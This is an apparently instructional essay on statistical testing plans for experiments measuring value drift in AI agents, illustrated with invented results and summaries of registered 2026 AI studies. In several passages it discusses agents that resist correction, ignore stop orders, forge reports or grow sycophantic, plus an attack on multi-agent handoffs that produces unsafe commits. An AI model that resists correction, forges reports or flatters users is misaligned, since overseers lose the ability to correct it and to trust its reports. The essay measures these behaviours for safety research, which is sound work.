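where g_jl is the weight of the arrow from j to l. If the denominator is zero, the new weight is zero. The first line hands on the alpha. The second repairs the arrows that used to pass through j. Its numerator adds the direct route from l to k to the route by way of j, and its denominator allows for alpha that would have gone from l to j and straight back again.

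Suppose the experimenters think that honesty and acceptance of correction matter equally after rule-keeping, and privacy comes next. They could use these weights:

| Arrow from | To honesty | To acceptance of correction | To privacy | To flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-keeping (starts with 0.05) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Honesty (starts with 0) | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Acceptance of correction (starts with 0) | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | 0 |
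| Privacy (starts with 0) | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

With the p-values from the example, the test runs as follows:

1. Rule-keeping passes at 0.05. Honesty and acceptance of correction receive 0.025 each.
2. Honesty, at 0.030, can't pass yet. Acceptance of correction can, and it sends 0.0125 to honesty and 0.0125 to privacy.
3. The weight of the arrow from honesty to privacy becomes (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) / (1 − 1/2 × 1/2) = 1.
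4. Honesty now has 0.0375 and passes. All of it goes to privacy, which then has the full 0.05.
5. Privacy fails at 0.071. Flattery never receives any alpha, so the test is over.

The experimenters make three claims without having to guess in advance whether to test honesty or acceptance of correction first. Bretz and colleagues note that when several hypotheses can be rejected at once, it makes no difference which is rejected first. They apply the method to a trial of two doses, where a dose's secondary outcome can be tested only after that dose succeeds on the primary outcome. An experiment on two memory designs could use the same graph.

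Arrows that pass alpha from later tests back to earlier ones cause problems. Asikanius and colleagues describe a hypothetical obesity trial of two doses with results at weeks 26 and 52. At week 26, the second dose has p = 0.046 and is not significant, because only three quarters of alpha is available to it. At week 52, a significant result for the first dose frees the remaining alpha, and the second dose's week 26 result becomes significant although its p-value is the same. A drift experiment with tests at sessions 100 and 200 could have the same problem if the team published after session 100. It is simpler to let alpha move only from earlier tests to later ones.

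A diagram also can't fully specify a testing plan without the numbers. Qiu, Yu and Guo mention the protocol of CANTOS, a trial that illustrated its plan with a chart of outcome families. Such a chart can fit either a serial or a parallel gate, because it doesn't show how to test within a family or how much alpha passes to the next one. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by registering the code that will turn five p-values into a list of claims.

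### When the primary outcome narrowly fails

The last column of this table shows what happens if the p-value for rule-keeping is 0.06 instead of 0.012 and the other four stay the same.

| Procedure | Claims in the example | Claims if rule-keeping has p = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Correction | Correction |
| Holm | Rules, correction | Correction |
| Fixed sequence, planned order | Rules, honesty | None |
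| Fixed sequence, correction moved to second | Rules, correction, honesty | None |
| Fallback (0.03, then 0.005 each) | Rules, honesty, correction | Correction |
| Serial gate, then Holm | Rules, correction | None |
| Parallel gate with Bonferroni, then Holm | Rules, correction | None |
| Parallel gate with truncated Holm, then Holm | Rules, honesty, correction | None |
| Graph above | Rules, correction, honesty | None |

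Under the fixed sequence, the serial gate and the graph, the experimenters can't make any of their claims if the primary test isn't significant. If that test has 80% power, it will miss the effect in one in five experiments where work really weakens rule-keeping. The parallel gates close as well, because honesty's p-value of 0.030 is above the 0.025 threshold it has to meet on its own.

Strict gates make sense in medicine because a drug that fails on its primary outcome will usually not be approved on the strength of that trial, so its secondary benefits matter less. In a drift experiment, however, an agent that ignores an order to stop is a problem whether or not it also skips checks. A strict gate suits a drift experiment when the secondary question depends on the primary one. For example, there is little sense in testing whether a reminder reverses the decline in rule-keeping before showing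 that there was a decline. When the five values are separate concerns, Holm or the fallback method is a better choice.

### Choosing the order

Moving acceptance of correction from fourth place to second gives the fixed sequence three rejections instead of two. The experimenters could have justified that order by how serious drift in each value would be, since an agent that resists correction is harder to stop once something else goes wrong. But they had to choose the order before seeing the data. Five values can be ordered in 120 ways, and an analyst who can choose the order afterwards can always put the smallest p-value first.

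Ordering outcomes by seriousness often conflicts with ordering them by chance of success, because the most serious failures tend to be rare. Like the FDA, Laporte and colleagues would start with a common outcome that matters to patients and put rarer events later, even if they are more important. They also recommend calculating the required sample size for every outcome in the sequence.

Suppose four of the tests have 80% power and the fifth, for a value that work changes only slightly, has a power of one third. If the experimenters move that test from second place to last, the expected number of rejections rises from about 1.6 to 2.5, but their chance of detecting the slight change drops from 27% to 14%. They can estimate power from a pilot, as long as the main experiment uses fresh histories.

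Theory can also suggest an order. If the experimenters believe that agents first learn to cut corners on rules and only later start to conceal it, they should test rule-keeping before honesty. If they then find drift in rule-keeping but not in honesty, the agents may not have reached the later stage, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. Theory can also give a reason not to test a value early, such as when work might push that value in both directions at once.

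The heart trial PLATO shows the danger of a fixed order. It compared ticagrelor and clopidogrel, two drugs that prevent blood clots, in 18,624 patients, and planned to test a long sequence of outcomes. Ticagrelor succeeded on every outcome until stroke, which affected 1.5% of patients on ticagrelor and 1.3% on clopidogrel (p = 0.22). The next outcome was death from any cause, at 4.5% on ticagrelor and 5.9% on clopidogrel (p < 0.001). According to Laporte and colleagues, it was risky to place stroke so early. Stroke was the rarest outcome in the sequence, and a stronger drug may prevent strokes caused by clots but cause more strokes from bleeding.

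An example from Laporte and colleagues suggests that the order matters, because the trial could have claimed that the drug saved lives if deaths had been tested before strokes. They nevertheless say that the order is "not overly important".

They do allow changes to the sequence during a trial, provided nobody has yet seen results broken down by treatment. In agent experiments, researchers can meet this condition by saving the transcripts and not scoring them until the order is final.

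### A striking result below the stopping point

The strongest evidence in the running example is for acceptance of correction (p = 0.004), but the experimenters may not claim this result under the planned sequence. Critics can fairly call this arbitrary, because another team with identical data could claim the result if it had planned a different order. In a more extreme example from the FDA, the first outcome has p = 0.59 and the second has p = 0.001. The second result doesn't count, although the guidance notes that Bonferroni would have accepted it.

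The usual reply is that the 5% guarantee belongs to the whole rule, including what the experimenters would have done with other data. If they would claim any result below 0.05 after the stop, they are running five uncorrected tests, with a false alarm rate of up to 23% for independent outcomes. An exception for striking results is less harmful but still not free. Suppose they follow the fixed sequence but also claim any later result with a p-value of 0.01 or less. If work changes nothing and the tests are independent, they will make at least one false claim with probability

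1 − 0.95 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.087.

This reply is correct about the error rate, but it doesn't make the fixed sequence a good choice. Experimenters who know they would not be willing to ignore a p-value of 0.004 can choose a plan beforehand that lets them claim it. The fallback plan does this, and it reduced power on rule-keeping by about 6 percentage points. For most drift experiments that loss seems acceptable, because nobody yet knows much about which values move first.

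The experimenters can also accept a looser error rate. Robertson and colleagues consider strict family-wise control unnecessary in exploratory work, where later experiments will check the findings. One alternative limits the probability of k or more false rejections. With k = 2, the Bonferroni threshold for five tests doubles to 0.02, and the experimenters can claim both rule-keeping and acceptance of correction, but with a higher risk of one false claim.

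The false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among all the claims made, is popular in fields that test thousands of hypotheses, but it can give strange results with only five. For a fixed sequence that controls this rate at 5%, Lynch and colleagues derive thresholds of mα/(m − i + 1), which for five tests are 0.05, 0.0625, 0.083, 0.125 and 0.25. All five p-values in the example would pass, including the 0.20 for flattery. The procedure still controls the false discovery rate, because one false claim among five counts as only a fifth of an error, but a client who is told that work makes agents more prone to flattery will want stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.20.

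Robertson and colleagues also cite an argument against correcting for multiple testing when checking for a drug's known, serious side effects. The same argument could apply to forged reports in a drift experiment.

### Reporting values that the experimenters cannot claim

Experimenters can adjust a p-value to match their testing procedure. Robertson and colleagues define the adjusted p-value as the smallest alpha at which the procedure would reject the hypothesis. In a fixed sequence, this is the largest p-value among that hypothesis and those before it in the order.

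| Value dimension | Unadjusted | Holm | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-keeping | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| Honesty | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| Privacy | 0.071 | 0.142 | 0.071 |
| Acceptance of correction | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.071 |
| Resistance to flattery | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The 0.071 for acceptance of correction comes entirely from the privacy result. It correctly describes the outcome of the procedure, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it as a measure of the evidence about correction.

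Confidence intervals are harder to adjust. Asikanius and colleagues work through an invented Alzheimer's trial with three outcomes tested in a fixed sequence. The first succeeds and the second fails, with p = 0.09. On the third, patients on the drug do better by 1.1 points, with an unadjusted 95% interval of 0.3 to 1.9 and p = 0.01, but the adjusted interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. Even for the successful first outcome, one end of the adjusted interval is zero, so that end adds nothing to the test result.

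They therefore advise leaving such adjusted intervals out of documents for doctors and patients. Researchers can report the primary outcome alone or add the secondary outcomes, clearly labelled as exploratory, with estimates and ordinary intervals but no p-values. Omitting the p-values makes it harder for readers to mistake a description for a claim, though they can still check whether an interval includes zero.

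The second option suits drift experiments, because a client needs to know how far each value may have moved. If changes in acceptance of correction have a standard deviation of 10 points and each arm has 40 histories, a p-value of 0.004 corresponds to a difference of about 6.6 points between arms. The experimenters could write that scores fell by 6.6 points more in the work arm, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 11, and that the plan did not allow a confirmatory claim.

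With five independent ordinary 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true value is 23%. Bonferroni intervals keep that chance to at most 5% and are still informative. Each would be a 99% interval, about a third wider, and the one for acceptance of correction would run from 0.7 to 12.5 points. That interval excludes zero, but the experimenters still shouldn't use it to make an extra claim, because this is the exception that raised the error rate to 8.7%.

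### Gates in published drift studies

A brief search found no published drift studies that test their outcomes through a gatekeeping procedure, though it could have missed one. Some studies use the word "gate" for other things. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 648 tasks that tests whether agents stay within their permissions, uses a "drift gate" to choose tasks. A task passes if an agent drifts in at least two of eight trial runs. This filter does not control the error rate of later comparisons.

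The closest example is the study of discussion groups by Zheng and colleagues, which sets three gates for its main claim. Discussion has to change the copies' decisions on most parts of the budget. The copies' personality answers also have to drift more than those of copies with neither a briefing nor a discussion, and more than those of copies with only a briefing. Requiring the claim to pass all three gates makes a false alarm less likely.

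But the two secondary measures, conformity and consistency of wording, get their own verdicts regardless of the primary outcome, with no correction across measures and scenarios. In the workforce scenario, conformity passed with p-values of 0.046 and 0.002 on the two comparisons it needed. Holm's procedure across all four secondary verdicts (two measures in two scenarios) would have compared the larger p-value with 0.0167, and conformity would have failed. A strict serial gate might have prevented the test, because one of the primary comparisons in that scenario narrowly missed significance in the analysis of whole runs.

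At least one AI experiment outside drift research has been stricter. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a randomised study of programs that language models write from scientific theories, registered a rule that no secondary result could change its verdict. The main test gave a null result, and under that rule the secondary results could describe it but not overturn it.

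## Claims that no drift occurred

In the invented results used to compare testing procedures, resistance to flattery had a p-value of 0.20. If memory content made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in one experiment out of five. A real decline could also produce it, and 40 histories per arm may be too few to tell which is the case. An experimenter therefore can't conclude from this test that work does not make agents more prone to flattery.

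The FDA's E9 guidance says it is inappropriate to conclude that two treatments are equivalent because a test found no significant difference. Researchers often do so anyway. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and nearly all of them relied on a non-significant result.

### Ruling out a change that matters

Every estimate has some error, so no experiment can show that a change is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. The experimenters first set an equivalence margin, the smallest difference that they would count as meaningful. If the margin is 5 points, they test one null hypothesis that work lowers scores by at least 5 points compared with neutral text, and another that it raises them by at least 5. If they reject both, each at a one-sided level of 0.05, they can conclude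 that the true difference is smaller than 5 points in either direction.

Statisticians call this procedure TOST, for "two one-sided tests". It gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end, one end for each test.

If changes in resistance to flattery have a standard deviation of 10 points, a p-value of 0.20 corresponds to scores falling 2.9 points further in the work arm. The standard error of that difference is 10 × √(2/40), or 2.24 points.

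| Null hypothesis | Test statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 2.9 / 2.24 = 1.29 | Not rejected (p = 0.20) |
| Extra fall of 5 points or more | (2.9 − 5) / 2.24 = −0.94 | Not rejected (p = 0.18) |
| Extra rise of 5 points or more | (2.9 + 5) / 2.24 = 3.53 | Rejected (p < 0.001) |

The 90% interval runs from a rise of 0.8 points to a fall of 6.6. It includes zero, so the experimenters can't claim drift. It also extends past the 5-point margin, so they can't claim stability either, even though the estimate itself is well inside that margin.

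With 160 histories per arm and the same estimate, the interval would span a fall of 1.1 to 4.7 points. The difference would be both significant (p = 0.01) and equivalent to zero within the margin. Work would make agents slightly more prone to flattery, but by less than the experimenters had decided would matter. Lakens's online chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* works through a similar case, in which a difference in mood is inconclusive with 15 people per group but both significant and equivalent with 200.

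A client who cares only about declines doesn't need the test for a rise. The remaining one-sided test is a non-inferiority test, which drug companies use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. Flattery fails this test too, because the p-value for ruling out a 5-point fall is 0.18.

### Where the margin comes from

E9 requires researchers to state the margin in the protocol and justify it on clinical grounds. The margin should also be smaller than the effects seen in earlier trials that compared the standard drug with something else. By the same reasoning, if earlier experiments found that biased memories lower honesty by 8 points, the margin in a drift experiment should be below 8. Otherwise, the experimenters could report a typical case of drift as stability.

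When theory and practice give no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This is convenient, but in drift experiments it could let teams with smaller samples treat larger changes as negligible. With 40 histories per arm, an equivalence test has 80% power only if the margin is at least about 6.6 points. A margin of 5 points needs 70 histories per arm, and a margin of 2 points needs 429.

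The margin can instead come from the claim the experiment tests. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026), an audit of a system in which language models pass internal states to each other, bases its margin on the system's overall gain. It does not use the gains on single tasks, because some are negative and others are no larger than noise. On one medical test, the 90% interval for the contribution under study was −1.34 to +2.14 points, so it did not rule out a contribution as large as the system's reported gain of 0.3.

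Researchers who haven't set a margin can report the smallest margin their data would pass, which is the endpoint of the 90% interval further from zero. For flattery, this is 6.6 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such figures as "exclusion bounds" and does not treat them as proof of equivalence. One of its replications could exclude only effects larger than 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper counts that result as inconclusive.

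The same paper warns that changes too small for its tests to exclude could build up over repeated use. In the running example, a real fall of 2 points over 200 sessions would be within a 5-point margin, but at the same rate it would reach 20 points after 2,000 sessions. A claim of stability therefore has to state how many sessions it covers.

### Flawed experiments that appear to show stability

A flaw that hides a real difference makes it harder to show drift in an ordinary test, but easier to show equivalence in an equivalence test. E9 warns that many flaws in the design or conduct of equivalence trials push the result towards equivalence. If a software fault stopped half the work agents from loading their memories, a true fall of 8 points would be measured as 4. If the honesty questions were so easy that every agent scored 98 before and after, the interval for the change would be narrow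 and close to zero, however much work had changed the agents.

Medical researchers guard against this by including a comparison that ought to show a difference. EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), guidance from the European drug regulator, describes a three-arm trial of a new drug, an established drug and a placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial could not have detected a working drug, and finding the two drugs similar means little.

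The drift experiment could add a third arm in which the experimenters plant notes that encourage dishonesty. They would claim stability only if honesty fell in that arm and honesty in the work arm stayed within the margin of the neutral arm.

### From one value to all five

The claim "at least one value drifted" is accepted if any of the five tests is significant, so it needs a correction for multiple tests. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that only joint claims like this one need it, so a claim about honesty based on the honesty test alone does not. Drug regulators are stricter, because a company that makes five separate claims also has five chances to make a false one.

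The claim "no tracked value drifted by 5 points or more" succeeds only if all five equivalence tests do. The five values are then co-primary outcomes, and the experimenters can test each at the full 0.05:

1. If the claim is false, at least one value has really changed by 5 points or more.
2. To make the claim, the experimenters have to pass the equivalence test for that value.
3. They would do so wrongly with a probability of at most 5%, whatever happens on the other four tests.

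Extra tests can only make this false claim less likely, but they also make a true one harder to establish. Five independent tests with 80% power each will all succeed with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. For a joint power of 80%, each test needs power of 0.8^(1/5), or about 96%. EMEA points out that in the worst case the probabilities of missing an effect add up. If each of the five tests has a 4% chance of missing, the chance that at least one misses is at most 20%, so 96% power each is enough however the scores are correlated.

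With a 5-point margin, 96% power requires about 108 histories per arm. The running example has 40 per arm, which gives each test only about 43% power. If nothing had drifted and the tests were independent, the experimenters would have less than a 2% chance of being able to claim that no drift occurred.

The penalty is smaller with fewer outcomes. *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* gives sample sizes for detecting an effect of half a standard deviation with 80% power. A trial needs 64 patients per group with one primary outcome, 78 if success on either of two is enough, and 83 if it must succeed on both. The FDA's 2022 guidance suggests about 90% power for each of two co-primary outcomes and advises careful thought before using more than two. Migraine trials can have two, because a drug may need to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom.

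Some statisticians would recover power by raising the significance level of each test. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) cites a proposal to do this, but the FDA rejects even 0.06 or 0.07 because it would weaken the evidence on each aspect of the disease. Raising the level can also directly raise the error rate of the whole claim. Suppose four values are perfectly stable and the fifth has fallen by exactly 5 points. A large experiment will almost always pass the first four tests, so the error rate of the whole claim is close to the level of the fifth test.

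The main test in the preregistered study *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) was of this kind of joint claim. Yuan trained a small language model on pairs of better and worse answers, then checked whether its accuracy stayed within 5 points on three tasks involving financial filings. Yuan did not correct for multiple tests because the model had to pass on all three tasks to support the claim that training preserved its abilities.

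| Task | Change in accuracy | 90% interval across test questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Equivalent |
| Writing a tool call | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Equivalence not shown |
| Sorting queries into categories | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not equivalent |

The tool-call result shows why the interval matters more than the estimate. The estimated loss of 3.52 points is inside the 5-point margin and clearly different from zero, but the interval includes losses greater than 5. A second interval, based on differences between the eight training runs, was inside the margin. Yuan had required both intervals to pass, which protects against an unusual set of questions as well as unusual runs. Yuan also acknowledges that the margin was a personal judgement rather than an outside standard.

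### Stable, shifted or unknown

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, applied a 5-point margin to drift caused by further training. They trained four models on mathematics and programming and measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including truthfulness, sycophancy and acceptance of correction. This gave 60 results for each training method.

| Training method | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
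|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked answers | 18 | 32 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers | 3 | 47 | 10 |

The researchers describe reinforcement learning as broadly preserving alignment, which fairly summarises 47 of the 60 results. They could not have claimed that no tracked behaviour drifted, because three results shifted, all in Llama 3.1 8B. The ten indeterminate results would have ruled out that claim even without those three.

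Many results can be indeterminate. In another experiment, Elcock and colleagues penalised two models for moving away from their original behaviour during training. With the strongest penalty, 13 of 112 narrower results shifted, 46 were equivalent and 53 were indeterminate. Treating every result that hadn't shifted as stable would raise the count of stable results from 46 to 99.

Testing one average against the margin would avoid the loss of power, but it would make it too easy to claim that no drift occurred, because opposite movements can cancel out. This happened in the pooled results that fell within Gringras's 2-point margin. EMEA similarly prefers narrow outcomes for equivalence trials, such as deaths from the disease rather than deaths from any cause, because unrelated events can hide a difference. An experiment on forgery would therefore count forged reports and leave out ordinary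 mistakes.

### Claims of benefit and warnings of harm

Drug regulators require less evidence to act on an apparent harm than to accept an apparent benefit. EMEA gives the example of a trial that misses its primary outcome but in which far fewer patients than expected die on the drug. The company would need further studies to support that benefit. If more patients die on the drug, the regulator may refuse a licence even if the trial's plan included no formal test of deaths.

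The multiple-testing rules in the FDA's 2022 guidance cover safety outcomes only if a trial formally tests them, so they don't support using a gatekeeping test to dismiss an unexpected sign of harm.

A company could easily misuse a gate in this way. Suppose it makes speed the primary outcome of a memory experiment and formally tests the five values only if memory makes agents faster. If it doesn't, the fall in acceptance of correction (p = 0.004) never gets a formal test. The rule prevents a doubtful claim about speed, but it also keeps the company's clients from hearing that agents may have become harder to stop. Missing a real change could do much more harm than a false warning, which would lead to a second experiment.

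One argument for some filtering is that people stop responding to warnings that are often wrong. Suppose a company checks 20 values before each release. One has declined, and the test has a 60% chance of detecting it. The other 19 are stable, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant decline. On average, each release produces 0.6 true warnings and almost 0.5 false ones, so about 44% of warnings are false. EMEA accepts false warnings in drug safety monitoring, and calls corrections for multiple testing "counterproductive" when researchers use many tests to flag possible risks. But it notes that false alarms are then uncontrolled and that each flag has to be judged against what is known about the drug.

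Both concerns are reasonable, and they conflict only if a warning has to meet the same standard as a claim. A company can investigate a possible decline in acceptance of correction without announcing that one has occurred. Following up a warning is easier with agents than with patients, because experimenters can repeat the test on fresh histories. If the value is stable, each experiment has a 2.5% chance of giving a false warning, so the chance of two in a row is about 0.06%.

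### Designs that control both kinds of error

The company could put harms in a separate family of tests. It would test speed at 0.05 and, whatever the result, test the five values at another 0.05 using Holm's procedure. With the p-values used earlier, it would report declines in rule-keeping and acceptance of correction even if memory had no effect on speed. The chance of at least one false claim across both families could reach 10%. But a false claim about speed and a false warning have different consequences, so there is little reason to make them share one error limit.

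Another option is to publish an interval for every value. E9 recommends intervals over hypothesis tests for most safety questions. The figures below assume a standard deviation of 10 points for each value.

| Value dimension | Extra fall in the work arm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-keeping | 5.8 | 1.3 to 10.2 |
| Honesty | 4.9 | 0.5 to 9.4 |
| Privacy | 4.1 | −0.4 to 8.5 |
| Acceptance of correction | 6.6 | 2.2 to 11.1 |
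| Resistance to flattery | 2.9 | −1.6 to 7.3 |

A list of significant results would leave out privacy and flattery. But their intervals show that privacy may have fallen by as much as 8.5 points and flattery by as much as 7.3, so neither value has been shown to be free of drift.

A company deciding whether to release an agent can also require proof that no value got much worse. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) combines this requirement with a test for benefit. At least one success measure has to improve, at a significance level corrected for multiple testing, and every protected measure has to pass a non-inferiority test at an uncorrected level. Requiring non-inferiority shifts the burden of proof, as the next table shows for one value, with a 5-point margin and 40 histories per arm.

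| True effect of work | Chance of release if only a significant decline blocks it | Chance of release if non-inferiority is required |
|---|---|---|
| No decline | 97.5% | 72% |
| 5-point decline | 40% | 5% |

A company benefits from running a small experiment under the first rule, because it is less likely to find harm, whereas the second rule makes release less likely when the experiment is small. The second rule is better for clients, but it can require a much larger experiment. With 40 histories per arm, a harmless agent that had to pass on each of five independent values would have only a 19% chance of release.

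### Margins for grave violations

A 5-percentage-point margin may suit a test of flattery, but it is far too wide for forged reports. If agents forge reports in 1% of neutral histories, a rise to almost 6% would count as no meaningful change. To rule out a rise of 1 percentage point with 80% power, the experimenters would need roughly 1,200 histories per arm.

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) studied a way of speeding up language models by running fewer of their internal components, which also made some models more willing to answer harmful requests. The paper's remedy left a rise in harmful answers of 0.6 to 2.6 points on 889 new requests, and passed a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin on two of three models. Rerunning an unmodified model with the prompts in a different order could change the rate by up to 2.75 points, so a much smaller margin would have been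 hard to test without more runs. But measurement noise can't determine how much harm is acceptable. A 3-point rise is small for one of the models, whose original rate under the same kind of attack was 46.6%, but it would quadruple the rate of a violation that normally occurs 1% of the time.

If no increase is acceptable, an equivalence test can't help, because a margin of zero would require an interval with no width. The experimenters can instead put an upper limit on the rate. If they find no forged reports in n independent histories, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For a limit of 1% they need 300 histories without a forgery, and for 0.1%, 3,000. EMEA similarly recommends that, for serious harms, the plan state how large a risk the trial will be able to exclude. A client can then decide before the experiment starts whether a limit of 1% is good enough.

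## What happened when AI experiments registered their outcomes

Choosing an outcome, a margin and a testing order in advance only helps if researchers follow the plan or report where they departed from it. Several AI teams registered their outcomes in 2026 and have described what happened to those plans. Five of the six experiments below don't study value drift, and the sixth comes close to it, but a drift experiment could have all the same problems.

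### Registered hypotheses that failed

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) compared keeping an agent's experience in an external memory with training it into the model's weights. The task was to reach a cube with a simulated robot arm, and a "teacher" model with a memory of its past attempts supplied the training examples. The primary hypothesis was that a model trained on the teacher's actions, lessons and reasoning would succeed at least 10 percentage points more often than one trained on the actions alone, at a significance level of 0.02. The first model succeeded in 26 of 100 attempts and the second in 25.

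Following a clause registered for this case, Tu withdrew the claim that training can store such memories. Tu did not assert the opposite, because the 95% interval runs from −11 to +13 points, which includes the target gain of 10 points. Only a difference of at least 14.2 points would have been significant, so a result of exactly 10 points would have failed. The power to detect a true gain of 10 points was about one in four, and raising it to 80% would have taken roughly 420 attempts per model. Tu calculated this only afterwards. For a second, harder task, Tu calculated the power in advance and left out the hypothesis because the test would have been uninformative.

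A registered secondary test gave a clearer result. A model that could look up the teacher's memory during the task succeeded 49 times, compared with 26 for the model trained on the lessons (p < 0.001). The researchers had predicted a small gap in their registration because they expected training to make the lookup unnecessary.

In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) asked whether small code models repair a failed program better when they learn what went wrong. To credit the error information, İşcan required it to beat both retrying without help and a placebo, a message in the same format with the useful content removed. This amounts to a serial gate. On 40 hard tasks, models given real error patterns passed the public tests on 10, and models given the placebo passed on 12. Models trained on error information passed 8 tasks, the same number as untrained models, while models trained on errors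 from the wrong tasks passed 10. The claim failed with both methods, but İşcan did not test whether error information and the placebo are equivalent and does not claim that they are.

İşcan required each planned system to pass a preliminary check before a full run, for example that there was something in the data to learn. Some failed, and İşcan recorded each failure as a finding in its own right. Drift researchers could likewise publish a failed check, for example if planting dishonest notes did not lower the honesty score.

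In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, Chen (2026) studied services that send each request to either a cheap or an expensive model. Logs of those choices might reveal who asks about sensitive topics, even if nobody can read the requests. Chen lists every registered primary outcome from a series of studies, with the date of each plan. Of the 12 entries with results, five met their criterion, five missed it, one partly met it, and one had too little data to decide.

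One of these outcomes was how well 20 routing choices distinguish people who often ask medical questions from people who never do. Chen measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the first group scores higher than one of the second, and required at least 0.75. All three studies used the same public dataset. The first found only 15 frequent askers when the plan required 30. The second met the criterion with an AUC of 0.7515 (interval 0.699 to 0.799), and the third missed it with 0.707. Chen could have reported a registered success by stopping after the second study, but now attributes that result to noise.

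### Plans that changed along the way

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how a user's requirements get lost or altered when one agent hands work to another. This resembles an agent forgetting its instructions, but it isn't drift, because no agent builds up experience. The researchers compared ordinary structured messages with a digitally signed list of requirements, which software checked against the final decision. Their primary outcome was an "unsafe commit", meaning that the system carried out a decision that violated an original requirement. Under attack, the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 69.4% with structured messages to 9.0% with the signed list.

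The researchers put their hypotheses into small families and applied Holm's procedure within each. The main family had three tests, a later family on a new attack had two, and another on a proposed defence had twelve. They made no correction across families, so the 5% limit on the chance of any false positive applies to each family, not to the whole set. One hypothesis could enter the main family only if the runs produced at least 60 usable cases. Qwen3-8B produced 61, but two other models produced 4 and 11, so for those models the researchers only described the result.

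The researchers finalised the original plan on 17 October 2026 and had made eleven numbered amendments by 12 November, six of them dated 21 October. In these amendments, they repaired the software that read the models' answers, replaced the second model, and added a third model, a new attack and a defence.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI changed their plan for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* after GPT-5.4, the model they were studying, was released. Before the release, they had the model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations and used these replies to forecast how often it would misbehave in each of 20 categories. The study concerns differences between model releases, not drift within an agent.

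Their primary hypothesis was that the forecasts would beat assuming the previous model's rates, and a secondary hypothesis was that they would beat estimates based on deliberately difficult prompts. The table gives the one-sided p-values at each stage.

| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
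| Revised 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The primary hypothesis failed at every stage. The last row corrects two errors. One had made the estimates from difficult prompts too weak. The other was a copying mistake that put the previous model's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both corrections counted against OpenAI's method. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not be called confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

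### A registered experiment on value dynamics

The experiment closest to a test of value drift began as a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support research projects. It would test a mathematical theory of how agents' wealth and goals change when their payouts depend on each other. One registered prediction was that a better-informed agent's wealth would grow faster, by exactly the difference in information. The other was that misalignment across a population would rise in proportion to the payoff from the misaligned goal and fall in proportion to the strength of correction.

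The proposal was for at most $1,500 in funding. Before the main runs, a test costing about $14 would check that the agents responded to the set-up, because in two earlier attempts with small models they had not. If the agents didn't respond, the project would stop and that result would be published. The Manifund listing had no bids in mid-June 2026.

The experiment has since gone ahead with Claude Opus 4.8 agents, at a cost of $138.76. The prediction about wealth held, with a largest error of 0.046 nats (a unit of information), within the registered limit of 0.05. The prediction about misalignment could not be tested because it assumes a population whose goals stay spread out, and the goals converged in all 72 runs. The proposal had set out what would follow if the predictions passed, if they failed and if the agents didn't respond, but it didn't cover the case where one passed and the other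 was untestable.

Although untested, the prediction matters for drift experiments that average over runs. The populations switched abruptly between states as incentives and correction changed. Near the switching point, runs with identical settings ended in different states, so their average would not describe any of them.

### When an amendment is harmless

An amendment can't bias a result if the researchers making it can't know which conclusion it will favour. Chen and colleagues made one such change after their first pilot failed. Qwen3-8B had wrapped its answers in an extra label, which made all of the checking model's verdicts unreadable. Before scoring any decisions, the researchers changed the software to remove the label in every condition.

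The researchers also finalized their last amendment before the analysis it governed, but this time they already knew the results of the attack. The amendment added a check that refuses to sign suspicious lists of requirements, and they took part of the check's word list from the attack texts. The check stopped all 76 unsafe commits under that attack, and all twelve tests in its family succeeded. The researchers call this a best case, since an attacker who chose other words might get through. The check also refused between 11% and 46% of ordinary requests, depending on the model.

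OpenAI's revision falls between these two. It lowered the p-value for the secondary hypothesis from 0.13 to 0.006. The revision is defensible because the team did not look at the outcomes until 21 April, but GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks by then, and outsiders have only the team's word that nobody looked earlier. The team was right to publish the results for both sets of forecasts, because readers can see how much depended on the change.

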